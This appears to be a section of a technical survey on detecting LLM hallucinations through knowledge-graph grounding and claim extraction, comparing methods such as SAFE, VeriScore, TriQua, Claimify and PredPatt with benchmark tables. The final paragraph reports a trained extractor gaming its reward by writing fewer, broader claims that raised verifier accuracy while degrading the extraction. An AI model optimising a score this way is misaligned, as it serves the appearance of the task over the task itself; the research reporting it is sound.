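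In *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026) gave 300 of these claims to GPT-4.1-mini. Its accuracy was 74.67% from memory and 84.00% when it also received every triple directly attached to the claim's entities. The second prompt also included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the triples may not explain the whole gain. Accuracy rose by almost 23 points on existence claims but didn't improve on claims that needed a chain of triples, perhaps because part of the chain lay further away in the graph.

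With the triples, GPT-4.1-mini correctly labeled 93.79% of the refuted claims but only 69.92% of the supported ones. Given the mix of labels, that works out to about 37 true claims rejected and about 11 false ones accepted. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute the gap to absence being easier to detect than presence. The two-label format probably adds to the problem, since a model that overlooks the relevant triple can't answer "unknown".

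BERT, a much smaller and older model, reached 92.68% on the full test set after training on FactKG's examples, compared with 77.65% for Kim and colleagues' original system. About half of the test inputs were too long for BERT and lost some of their triples. Its high score may therefore depend partly on patterns in how the claims were written, and BERT might do worse on sentences from a chatbot.

Shami and colleagues tested the reverse task, in which language models judge whether facts from existing graphs are true. They ran GPT-4o mini and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 13,530 facts from three datasets. The models answered either from memory or with web pages from a Google search. The search excluded the graphs' original sources, such as Wikipedia, to keep the check independent. The table gives the best F1 any single model reached at finding false facts.

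| Dataset | Facts that are true | From memory | With web pages | Flagging every fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FactBench | 54% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| DBpedia | 85% | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| YAGO | 99% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The FactBench result is the least realistic, because its false facts are altered versions of true ones and make up nearly half the set. The other two datasets contain facts sampled from real graphs and labelled by people, and errors are much rarer. YAGO has only about 14 false facts, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the true facts would outnumber them. Web pages helped a lot on FactBench but hardly at all on the other two. Combining the models by majority vote raised the best DBpedia score only to 0.40.

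These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better. The DBpedia facts also come from a 2015 version of the graph, so a model could be marked wrong for finding newer information. Errors in the graph matter as much as the models' scores to anyone who wants to use it as the reference. Of the sampled DBpedia facts, 15% were false, and a checker that relied on them would approve the same errors in an output.

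### When the answer is an entity in the graph

In *knowledge base question answering*, a system retrieves the part of a graph around the entities in a question, and a language model picks one of the retrieved nodes as the answer. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, the model should pick the node for Canberra. The node already has an identifier, so a checker doesn't need to link the answer to the graph. But the model may still rely on its memory or misread the relations, and pick Sydney.

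*KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) classifies each returned entity separately. It represents every node by an embedding of its name and marks which entities the question mentions and which the model returned. It also adds a node for the question and links it to the entities mentioned there. A graph neural network and a small classifier then estimate whether each returned entity is a hallucination.

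Unlike GCA and HRKG-HD, KG-Guard needs labelled examples. Sawczyn and colleagues created them by running a question-answering system on existing benchmarks and labelling every entity outside the official answers as a hallucination. If a benchmark's list of answers is incomplete, correct answers missing from the list are labelled as hallucinations, much as the closed-world assumption treats true triples missing from the knowledge graph as false.

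KG-Guard was tested on two English datasets based on Freebase, an older knowledge graph, and on PUGG, a Polish dataset based on Wikidata. The table gives F1 scores for finding hallucinated entities.

| Method | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions | PUGG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 10 samples | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge, with the model's reasoning | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
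| Flagging every answer | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

KG-Guard has a clear lead in F1 only on WebQSP. On the other two datasets, about 72% of the returned entities are wrong, so flagging every returned entity does nearly as well. AUC-PR separates the methods better on those two datasets, where KG-Guard scored 94.2 and 90.0, compared with about 72 for guessing. KG-Guard therefore ranks answers by risk much better than its F1 suggests.

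Sawczyn and colleagues also sent the names of flagged entities back to the answering model and had it try again, up to five times. The F1 of the answers rose by 13.0 to 14.5 points, mostly after the first retry, but these before-and-after figures don't separate the effect of the flags from the effect of retrying. Retrying can't produce the right answer if the retrieved part of the graph doesn't contain it, because the model chooses from the same nodes each time.

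## What do short claims and triples leave out?

An error is easy to locate in a claim that contains only one fact, but the claim may lack the context a verifier needs to judge it. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million in 2026, excluding the overseas departments. RefChecker's method turns this into the triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and puts the year and the exclusion in two more triples. A verifier that checks the population triple alone may find a higher figure that includes the overseas departments and reject the triple, even though the original sentence is true.

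Keeping the year and the exclusion in the claim avoids that mistake. But if the year is wrong, the whole claim fails, and the reader must again search a sentence for the faulty part.

### Six kinds of loss

The examples in this table are mostly adapted from TriQua's prompts.

| Missing element | Source sentence | Claim without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Alice played for Team B in 2008. | Alice played for Team B. |
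| Condition | Customers get a full refund if they cancel within a week. | Customers get a full refund. |
| Negation | No toxic spill has occurred. | A toxic spill has occurred. |
| Attribution | Critics described the film as thrilling. | The film is thrilling. |
| Relation among several things | Andrew Fire and Craig Mello shared the 2006 Nobel Prize in medicine for discovering RNA interference. | Fire won a Nobel Prize. Mello won a Nobel Prize. |
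| Identity | Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. | Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. |

These losses can hide an error or make a true sentence look false. Without the year, the claim about Alice is easier to support, so a verifier may accept it even if 2008 is wrong, and the error goes unnoticed unless another claim covers the date. Without the condition, the refund claim is broader than the original sentence, so a verifier may reject it even though the sentence is true. The two claims about Fire and Mello would both be true even if the men had won in different years for different work.

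The Jansson example comes from *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024). The claim is false for the footballer Ann Jansson, but a search may return a page about another Ann Jansson that seems to support it.

### Rewriting the claim after extraction

FActScore could leave "he" in a claim because it compared all claims from a biography with that person's Wikipedia article. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues released in 2024, searches Google instead, so its claims have to name their subjects. It extracts claims with nearly the same prompt as FActScore, then has a language model replace vague references in each one. In a separate call for each claim, the model judges whether it is relevant enough to check. Bang and colleagues describe using a search engine as a compromise between accuracy, accessibility and timeliness.

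SAFE's relevance check can discard claims that deserve checking. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), who introduce a competing checker, *VERISCORE*, ran SAFE's extraction steps on five texts. The relevance check removed 11% of the 211 claims, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One of these relevant claims gave the construction dates of a castle in Sicily, in an answer to a question about beautifully decorated castles.

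Even when a claim names its subject, a checker can miss good evidence. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which SAFE rejected the claim that Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support the claim, but SAFE read only the short snippets in Google's search results.

Names can also be ambiguous. Gunjal and Durrett's remedy is the *molecular fact*, a claim with just enough context to identify what it is about. It has to meet two criteria. *Decontextuality* requires that the claim mean the same on its own as it did in the answer. *Minimality* requires that it add as little as possible, which they define by the evidence that would still support it. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of rewrites that meet the first criterion, and $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support a rewrite $m$, the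 best choice is

$$m^{*} = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} |\mathcal{E}(m)|.$$

"Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is a better description than one that also gives her date of birth and club. Few articles about her matches would mention her date of birth, so a verifier could reject a true claim about a match because the article it is using doesn't confirm that date.

Nobody can count all those documents, so Gunjal and Durrett approximate the rule with two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo. The first asks for the claim's main subject and whether others share that name. If so, the model chooses a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or year of birth. The second prompt has the model add that detail to the claim. The name Charles Osgood needs such a detail, but Julius Robert Oppenheimer doesn't. This method relies on the model's memory, so a namesake missing from it could still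 cause confusion.

Gunjal and Durrett tested the method on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. A small entailment model compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of all the namesakes. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and, when the model found the claim supported, the support came from the right person's page.

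| Form of the claim | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims | Average words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic fact | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| SAFE's rewriting | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 |
| Simple prompt to add context | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 |

All three kinds of rewriting helped, but they differed overall by only about 9 to 20 claims. Molecular facts did best on unsupported claims but still got more than 60% of them wrong. The simple prompt had the highest overall accuracy, but it tends to add unnecessary details. In a manual review of 25 claims per method, 56% of its rewrites contained too much detail, compared with 24% of the molecular facts and none of SAFE's rewrites. However, 76% of SAFE's rewrites were still ambiguous.

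Adding too much context to a true claim can make a verifier reject it. Suppose an answer contains the claim "The album was released in 2018", and a rewriting step expands it to "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If an article gives the date without calling the album a compilation, the verifier accepts the original claim but rejects the longer one. The checker then flags the date claim, although only the added description lacks support.

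To find out how often this could happen, Gunjal and Durrett had a language model write articles that supported every fact in an answer except one that the rewriting had added. After reviewing the failures by hand, they estimated that 1.7% of claims had a needless and harmful addition with SAFE's rewriting, compared with 9.6% with the simple prompt. For biographies with 35 facts each, that would be about one claim in every two biographies for SAFE and three per biography for the simple prompt. Real articles may omit the added detail less often, since the model wrote these specifically to omit it. The experiment didn't include molecular facts, so their rate is unknown.

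### Extracting claims with their modifiers

VeriScore, the checker from Song and colleagues, replaces pronouns as it extracts claims, so it has no separate rewriting step. To do this, it reads each sentence of the answer along with up to three sentences before it and one after. If the answer responds to a question, it reads the question too. It extracts *verifiable claims*, each of which describes one event or state "with all necessary modifiers", such as time and place. It skips advice, opinions and fiction, while FActScore and SAFE try to turn everything into claims.

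Song and colleagues give the example "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S.," which VeriScore keeps as one claim. The founding, the year and the place all need support, so a wrong year makes the whole claim unsupported.

Three raters compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. But the raters had to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is prompted to produce. Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the unverifiable claims. The comparison shows that VeriScore's lists are cleaner, but it doesn't measure whether they lead to better verdicts.

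Longer claims are harder to verify. In a sample of answers to everyday questions, VeriScore's claims averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's claims from biographies. When people checked 320 VeriScore claims against search results, they found 55% supported and 3% contradicted, and couldn't decide on the other 42%. A typical unsupported claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era. Song and colleagues searched for more evidence on 15 of the undecided claims, but could confirm only one and weakly contradict another.

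Some claims lose their point when they are shortened. In another example from the same work, Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without establishing whether the victory strengthened the reputation.

VeriScore also adopts SAFE's method of penalising answers with too few claims, which FActScore's average does not do. The evaluator chooses $K$, the number of supported claims a complete answer should contain. If an answer has $S$ supported claims out of $N$, its precision is $P = S/N$, its recall is $R = \min(S/K, 1)$, and the score is their F1. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims per answer, which was 26 for biographies. A biography with 13 claims, all supported, would then score 0.67 instead of 1. This method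 rewards length even when a short answer is enough. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, keeps VeriScore's definition of a claim.

### Showing the verifier both versions

A claim rewritten with context can contain several facts, and the verifier may not know which one to judge. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. The short claim "He was a director" is true, but a verifier can't tell who "he" is. Adding context turns it into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false because it now includes the wrong date, an error that belongs to a separate claim.

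DnDScore gives the verifier the short claim, the rewritten claim and the source, and instructs it to judge only the short claim. The rewritten claim supplies context, such as who "he" refers to. A single prompt can produce both the short and rewritten claims, so the extractor doesn't need a separate rewriting step.

Wanner and colleagues applied several combinations of splitting and rewriting to the same set of biographies, which 12 language models had written. The table gives the average share of claims that the verifier accepted.

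| How the claims were made | Short claim alone | Rewritten claim alone | Short claim with context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split, then add context | 33.0% | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| One prompt for both | 35.9% | 47.7% | 51.6% |
| Add context, then split | – | 44.6% | 61.5% |

In the last row, the claims come from sentences already rewritten to include context, and the verifier receives the whole rewritten sentence as context for each claim. Adding context before extracting claims repeats background facts, such as Tarantino being an American filmmaker, across sentences, which could inflate the score. But filtering out repetitive and uninformative claims lowered the score only from 61.5% to 59.2%.

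The same biographies thus score between 33% and 62%, depending on how a checker handles context. A higher score may mean that the verifier stopped rejecting true claims with unclear subjects, or that it treated the added context as established and accepted claims it should have questioned. DnDScore relies on the verifier, here a 7-billion-parameter model, to read two statements and judge only one. It also needs another short claim to include the date, since "He was a director" now passes even though the sentence is wrong.

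### Triples with qualifiers

TriQua keeps context attached to a fact but lets the verifier mark each part separately. It writes a simple fact as an ordinary triple and a more complex one as a base triple with *qualifiers*, as Wikidata does. The France sentence becomes (France, has population of, 64.5 million) with one qualifier for the year 2026 and another for the exclusion of the overseas departments. HRKG-HD also adds qualifiers to triples when it compares an answer with further samples.

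The extraction prompt has a rule for each of the losses in the table above:

- Times, places, conditions and exceptions become qualifiers.
- Negations stay inside the relation, as in "has not been reported", and so do hedges such as "may". Otherwise the base triple would assert the opposite of the sentence, or more than the sentence does.
- When someone reports or estimates something, that person or body becomes the subject and the reported content becomes the object.
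- Relations among several things become one triple with several qualifiers. For Andrew Fire's Nobel Prize, the qualifiers give the year, the person he shared it with and the discovery.
- Names replace pronouns, and a phrase such as "the chemical plant" gets enough detail to identify the plant.

A general property that doesn't bear on the base triple, such as a prizewinner's place of birth, becomes a separate triple. TriQua splits long texts into chunks and supplies the previous chunk as context. About 44% of the facts it extracted from biographies had at least one qualifier.

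TriQua joins the triple and its qualifiers into one search query to find evidence. The verifier then labels the whole fact as entailed, contradicted or neutral. If the fact isn't entailed, the verifier must also list every component that failed, and the program looks for the listed words in the triple and its qualifiers. This simple text match depends on the verifier copying the faulty words exactly.

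### Partial credit for a partly wrong fact

TriQuaScore counts the base triple as one unit and each qualifier as another, so a fact with $m$ qualifiers has $m + 1$ units. The score is the share of distinct units that the evidence supports. Suppose the reference gives the population of 64.5 million for 2026, and a model writes:

> France is located in Europe. As of 2006, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments.

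Only the year is wrong.

| Scoring | Supported | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VeriScore, two sentences | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| TriQua, all-or-nothing for each fact | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| TriQua, partial credit | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| RefChecker, four triples | 3 of 4 | 75% |

The population fact scores zero under all-or-nothing scoring. Partial credit gives it two of three units and shows the reader that the year is the problem. RefChecker reaches the same 75% if its verifier accepts the bare population triple. TriQua's advantage is that its verifier checks the population together with the year and the exclusion, so it is less likely to compare the population with the wrong figure.

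However, which part of a claim the verifier marks as wrong can depend on the evidence. If the search returned a table for 2006, the verifier might mark the number as wrong instead of the year. Either verdict is reasonable, because the error lies in the combination of the two. Partial credit can also be too generous. A claim that pairs a correct dose of a medicine with the wrong group of patients would earn half the points, even though nobody should follow it.

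Liu and colleagues acknowledge that checking every component separately can also be too strict. On short claims with supplied evidence, judging the whole claim worked better than TriQua.

### TriQua's scores against human ones

Liu and colleagues tested TriQua, RefChecker and VeriScore on the 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had annotated for FActScore. All three used the same language model, Qwen3.5-397B, and found Wikipedia passages in the same way. The mean error is the average distance between a checker's score and the human score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

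| Method | Pearson | Spearman | Mean error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 0.892 | 0.879 | 0.085 |
| VeriScore | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.090 |
| TriQua | 0.893 | 0.873 | 0.082 |
| TriQua, all-or-nothing | 0.882 | 0.862 | 0.092 |
| TriQua, counting repeated units | 0.891 | 0.868 | 0.085 |

TriQua and RefChecker performed almost equally well. TriQua's mean error was about a quarter of a percentage point lower, while RefChecker ranked the biographies slightly better. TriQua also had the lowest mean error with each of four other language models. The gap was largest with GPT-OSS-120B, where TriQua's mean error was 0.079 and RefChecker's was 0.101.

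The last two rows suggest that most of TriQua's advantage comes from how it counts. With all-or-nothing scoring, its mean error was higher than VeriScore's for all five language models, even though the extracted facts were the same. Its lead over RefChecker in the table also disappears if it counts repeated units more than once. For example, from a sentence saying that Ronaldo won two trophies with Corinthians, TriQua may extract two facts that both carry the qualifier (played for, Corinthians), which makes four units for three pieces of information. The human scores come from atomic facts, so a checker that divides text into similarly small units has an advantage in this test.

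### How faithful are the extracted facts?

Biographies contain few complicated statements, so Liu and colleagues also extracted facts from 200 GPT-4 answers to LongFact, a set of questions about subjects such as business, psychology and virology. Two language models then judged whether the source text supported each fact and whether the fact made sense without that text.

| Method | Faithful to the source (Qwen / GLM) | Self-contained (Qwen / GLM) |
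| --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 92.9% / 90.6% | 91.3% / 92.4% |
| VeriScore | 97.0% / 95.7% | 98.0% / 96.8% |
| TriQua | 98.5% / 98.1% | 95.4% / 94.2% |

On biographies, all three methods scored above 99% for faithfulness, so the weakness of plain triples appears mainly in harder texts. VeriScore's claims were more often self-contained than TriQua's, but Liu and colleagues found that VeriScore sometimes adds context that isn't in the source.

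The faithfulness test covers only some of the losses. A fact fails if it drops a condition, a hedge or a word like "most", but passes if it drops a date or a place, as long as the core statement stays the same. The triple "Alice played for Team B" would pass, although a checker could no longer use it to detect a wrong year. The test also ignores facts that the extractor missed. RefChecker produced 5,198 triples from these answers and TriQua produced 10,032 facts, but nobody checked how much of the difference was due to missing content.

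The two judges agreed only moderately, with Cohen's kappa on LongFact ranging from 0.52 to 0.70 across the methods and tests. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all labels are the same, as they are here, but the disagreement still leaves the exact percentages uncertain. However, both judges ranked the methods in the same order on faithfulness.

Qualifiers can also introduce errors. Given the sentence "Apple announced a product, according to a press release published on Monday," an extractor may attach "Monday" to the announcement instead of the press release. The judges found misused qualifiers in 1.6% to 2.2% of the LongFact facts that had qualifiers, with a kappa of 0.42. They were told to accept qualifiers that were structurally imperfect but still meaningful, so stricter judges would find more errors.

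## How do rule-based extractors compare with learned ones?

Some extractors apply hand-written rules to the grammar of a sentence, and others use a language model to write out the facts. Rule-based extractors are predictable and stay close to the original wording, while language models write more readable claims but can add or change information. In an experiment that ran both on the same biographies, the rule-based system misrepresented the text more often than the prompted models, and it needed a language model to turn its output into sentences. Newer systems mostly use a language model to extract the claims, and at least one then applies rules to check them.

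### What makes an extraction good?

A good extraction is faithful to the text, complete, atomic and understandable alone. These are some ways to fail with the song sentence:

| Property | Extraction without it |
| --- | --- |
| Faithful | "A Flock of Seagulls first performed 'I Ran (So Far Away)' in 1982." |
| Complete | No claim mentions the year. |
| Atomic | "A Flock of Seagulls is an English band that first performed 'I Ran (So Far Away)' in 1983." |
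| Understandable alone | "They first performed it in 1983." |

The first claim changes the year and so hides the sentence's error from the verifier.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, measure three of these properties but not atomicity, because splitting has no clear end point. The claim that California and New York banned plastic bags can be split into one claim for each state, but each of those could be split again, until the list includes "California exists". They also cite earlier studies in which smaller claims didn't consistently improve fact-checking.

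They measure whether a claim can be understood on its own by whether the missing context changes the verdict, since people's judgements are subjective and can miss a problem. In one of their examples, a sentence says that John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views on a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems clear, but a search might find that he opposes healthcare regulation, and the checker would then reject a claim that was true in its context.

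Their test has three steps:

1. A language model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible.
2. The checker searches for evidence for each version separately.
3. The verifier determines whether each version's evidence supports it, and whether the evidence for the short version also supports the long one.

If adding the context changes the verdict, the extractor left out something important. Sometimes the claim passes with and without the context, but on different evidence. For example, a sentence may call Stephen Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies, while the extracted claim says only that Miller has been described as an architect. A search could "confirm" this claim with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings. Metropolitansky and Larson consider this a problem whenever the reason for a verdict matters, as it does for anyone who wants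 to see the evidence. The test's result also depends on the search engine and the verifier, so the same claim could pass in one checker and fail in another.

### Claimify

Claimify, the extractor that Metropolitansky and Larson introduce, takes a question and its answer and works in four stages:

1. *Splitting.* A program divides the answer into sentences and attaches neighbouring sentences as context.
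2. *Selection.* A language model discards sentences that contain nothing verifiable and removes unverifiable parts from the rest.
3. *Disambiguation.* The model looks for words and grammar that allow more than one reading. If readers would probably agree on one reading, it rewrites the sentence to make that reading explicit. Otherwise it discards the sentence.
4. *Decomposition.* The model writes the claims and puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets warn that this part is less reliable than the rest.

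Claimify's third stage, its most unusual, discards a sentence if the context doesn't settle what it means. Suppose a sentence credits AI with progress in renewable energy and sustainable farming "at Company A and Company B". It could mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that each made progress in one. If the context says that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, the second reading is likely. If the context only calls both companies "environmental pioneers", Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. A hallucination checker that used Claimify would then miss any error in that sentence.

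Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with the extractors from VeriScore, SAFE and DnDScore on 396 long answers by Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o for all four. They report that the source text entailed 99% of Claimify's claims and that Claimify had the best coverage scores, which reward capturing verifiable content and leaving out the rest. To measure coverage, three annotators first marked which of 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim. Even this step was difficult, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (another statistic that corrects for chance), rose from only 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one.

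GPT-4o also judged whether the source entailed each claim. It agreed with people on 75 of 80 sampled claims, which is good but not precise enough to distinguish extractors that differ by a point or two. The test also used the criteria that Claimify's stages were designed to meet.

### Reading facts off a parse

A rule-based extractor begins with a *dependency parse*, which records the grammatical links between the words of a sentence. Parsers usually learn from annotated sentences, so "rule-based" describes only what happens after parsing. For the song sentence, a simplified parse would contain these links:

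| Link | From | To |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | performed | band |
| Object | performed | "I Ran (So Far Away)" |
| Time | performed | 1983 |
| Name | band | A Flock of Seagulls |
| Modifier | band | English |
| Modifier | band | new wave |

One rule takes the verb as the predicate and its subject, object and other attached phrases as arguments, giving the tuple (A Flock of Seagulls; first performed; "I Ran (So Far Away)"; in 1983). Another rule turns each modifier into a statement with "is", such as (A Flock of Seagulls; is; English). The extractor can split the longer tuple into triples or leave it whole.

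The rules only rearrange words already in the text, so the year is still 1983. But they pass on any mistake in the parse. The song's title contains a subject and a verb, so if the parser overlooks the quotation marks, the rules might extract (I; ran; so far away).

Researchers call this task *open information extraction* when the relation can be any phrase in the text, not just one from a fixed list. ClausIE and Stanford OpenIE are two well-known systems. Another system, PredPatt, extracts predicates and their arguments from a parse and adds only short markers, such as "is" for a property or "poss" for possession.

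A checker can also skip the tuples and judge the links in a parse directly. Goyal and Durrett did this in 2020 by asking whether the source entails each link, according to Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*. In the song sentence, the link between "performed" and "1983" should fail and the others should pass, which locates the error without anyone writing a claim. Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli (2024) object in *FENICE* that this approach compares sentences with sentences, which suits summaries poorly because one summary sentence often condenses several facts.

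### Models that write the facts

A learned extractor reads the text and generates the facts word by word. REBEL, an earlier model of this kind, generates triples using only a fixed set of relation types. That is useful for filling a knowledge graph, but a hallucination checker that used it would miss every statement whose relation isn't in the set.

Prompted language models don't have this restriction. FActScore prompts a model to break a sentence into independent facts and gives it worked examples. The model can use words that aren't in the sentence to replace a pronoun or complete a fragment, but it can also add information that isn't there. A prompt doesn't guarantee good claims, either. Song and colleagues found that FActScore's prompt had turned part of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty into "His notable film credits include The Game", with the pronoun left in place.

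Developers can also have a large model extract claims from many texts and train a small model to imitate it, a method called *distillation*. FENICE, a checker for summaries, extracts claims with either GPT-3.5 or a small T5 model that Scirè and colleagues trained on about 431,000 examples of GPT-3.5's output. Measured against claims written by people, GPT-3.5's claims had an F1 of 74.9 and the T5 model's had 73.4.

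These scores measure how many words each claim shares with the closest claim in the other list. They show that the small model imitates the large one well, but they are a poor test of faithfulness. If an extractor changed only the year in a seven-word claim, the claim would still score 6/7, or 86%.

### Six extractors on the same biographies

Wanner and colleagues, whose team includes everyone behind DnDScore, tested PredPatt and five prompts on the same texts. They used the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 language models, each of which wrote about 500 people. To compare the extractors they defined *DecompScore*, the average number of claims per biography that are supported by the sentence they came from. For a set of biographies $B$, where $C_b$ is the set of claims extracted from biography $b$ and $s(c)$ is the sentence that claim $c$ came from,

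$$\text{DecompScore} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\sum_{c \in C_b}\mathbb{I}[s(c)\text{ supports }c].$$

The judge was a version of Llama that received the original sentence and one claim at a time.

| Extractor | DecompScore |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt with new, hand-split examples | 42.3 |
| FActScore's prompt | about 32 |
| FActScore's examples with an instruction to split as much as possible | about 32 |
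| PredPatt, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 29.2 |
| Prompt that includes a dependency parse | 27.1 |
| Prompt from WiCE, a dataset for checking Wikipedia claims | 20.0 |

For their best prompt, Wanner and colleagues split FActScore's 21 example sentences again by hand, until each claim stated a property of one thing or a relation between two. They drew on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism and on neo-Davidsonian semantics, which also inspired the question-answer pairs in QASemConsistency. Two prompts with different instructions but the same examples scored about the same, while new examples added about 10 claims per biography.

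PredPatt's score was not far below FActScore's, but its claims were worse. The original sentence supported only 86% of them, compared with about 97% for the best prompt. PredPatt turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil", and a sentence about John Nash earning "his bachelor's and master's degrees" into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".

The rules may not have caused all of these errors. PredPatt's raw output is often ungrammatical, and the judge needed full sentences, so Wanner and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite it. In the Nash example, PredPatt may have marked "bachelor" as the owner of a degree, and GPT-3.5 then turned the mistake into fluent English. Other errors could have come from GPT-3.5 alone. The score of 29.2 measures PredPatt and GPT-3.5 together, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rules worked before the rewriting.

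Putting a parse in the prompt didn't help either, and DecompScore dropped from 32 to 27. The parse was long, so the prompt had room for only one fixed example instead of seven. But cutting FActScore's prompt to one fixed example changed its DecompScore by less than 1%, so the missing examples probably don't explain the drop. The claims produced with the parse often still contained phrases joined by "and" that should have been split.

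A higher DecompScore isn't always better, because the score counts claims whether or not they are useful. "California exists" would add a point, and so would a repeated claim. The claims from FActScore's prompt often repeat each other with one detail added, for example that Nash earned a degree, that he earned a degree in mathematics, and that he earned it in 1948. WiCE's prompt scored lowest because it splits less, although nearly all of its claims were faithful and its coverage was good. If atomicity isn't a goal in itself, as Metropolitansky and Larson hold, there is little reason to prefer a score of 42.3 to one of 20.0.

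The choice of extractor also changed the FActScore of identical texts. PredPatt's claims led to low scores, and the prompt with the highest DecompScore led to lower FActScores than most of the others. Wanner and colleagues argue that the best extractor gives the most reliable estimate of a text's accuracy, but they had no human scores to test this against.

Wanner and colleagues also recalculated the FActScores after removing claims that the original sentence didn't support. The scores fell in only 4 of 84 cases, by at most 0.2%, and generally rose in the others, so some of the errors attributed to the models that wrote the biographies had come from the extractor. They recommend always filtering out such claims, though this can't restore anything the extractor missed.

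This experiment doesn't show which kind of extractor is better for detecting hallucinations. To find out, someone would have to run PredPatt and a prompted model, each with the same verifier, on texts where people had marked the errors, and count how many of those errors each combination found.

### What training adds

Hu and colleagues compared four learned extractors for RefChecker. To measure precision and recall, they had GPT-4 Turbo judge whether each extracted triple was faithful to the answer and add any missing triples. Human reviewers checked 30 samples and agreed with 93.7% of its precision judgements and 91.9% of its recall judgements.

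| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Seconds per extraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 82.2 | 68.2 | 71.3 | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 90.5 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 1.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, prompted | 86.7 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 92.4 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 8.7 |

Training raised Mistral's F1 by 15 points without slowing it down, mostly because it missed fewer facts. The trained model even outperformed Mixtral, which had produced the triples it was trained on. One possible reason is that Hu and colleagues took the training questions from the same three datasets as their benchmark. Mistral was trained on 10,000 answers to similar questions, while Mixtral had only two examples in its prompt. Mistral's advantage might be smaller on other kinds of text. GPT-4's lead could also be partly due to being judged by a closely related model.

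Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained an extractor for the verifier it would work with. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 13,700 extractions by the 405-billion-parameter version of the same model, then used reinforcement learning. The small model wrote several extractions for each input, and training reinforced those with an above-average reward. The reward gave equal weight to correct formatting, bringing the verifier's output close to the human label, and meeting a checklist of quality criteria that a 70-billion-parameter model applied.

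They tested the extractor in six settings. Four use biographies from the collection that also supplied the reinforcement-learning data, and two use answers to general questions. The table averages the macro-F1 of the resulting verdicts. In the first two rows, the figures for general questions come from another team's experiments.

| Extractor | Claims per text | Biographies | General answers | All six |
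| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 67.7 | 61.1 | 65.5 |
| Llama 8B, VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 74.7 | 59.9 | 69.8 |
| Llama 8B, new prompt | 7.8 | 71.6 | 64.3 | 69.2 |
| Llama 405B, new prompt | 8.7 | 74.4 | 64.5 | 71.1 |
| Llama 8B, new prompt and training | 8.1 | 76.0 | 63.2 | 71.7 |

The trained 8B model had the highest overall score, slightly above a model 50 times its size. But all of the improvement came from the biographies, the kind of text it was trained on. On general answers, it scored about a point lower than the same model with only the prompt, so the results give no reason to expect gains on other kinds of text.

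A model trained this way can also learn to raise the verifier's accuracy in ways that make the extraction worse. When Magomere and colleagues rewarded only formatting and the verifier's accuracy, the model wrote fewer, broader claims, 1.5 per sentence instead of 2.0 on one set of biographies. Macro-F1 rose on those biographies but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 on one of the two sets of general answers.

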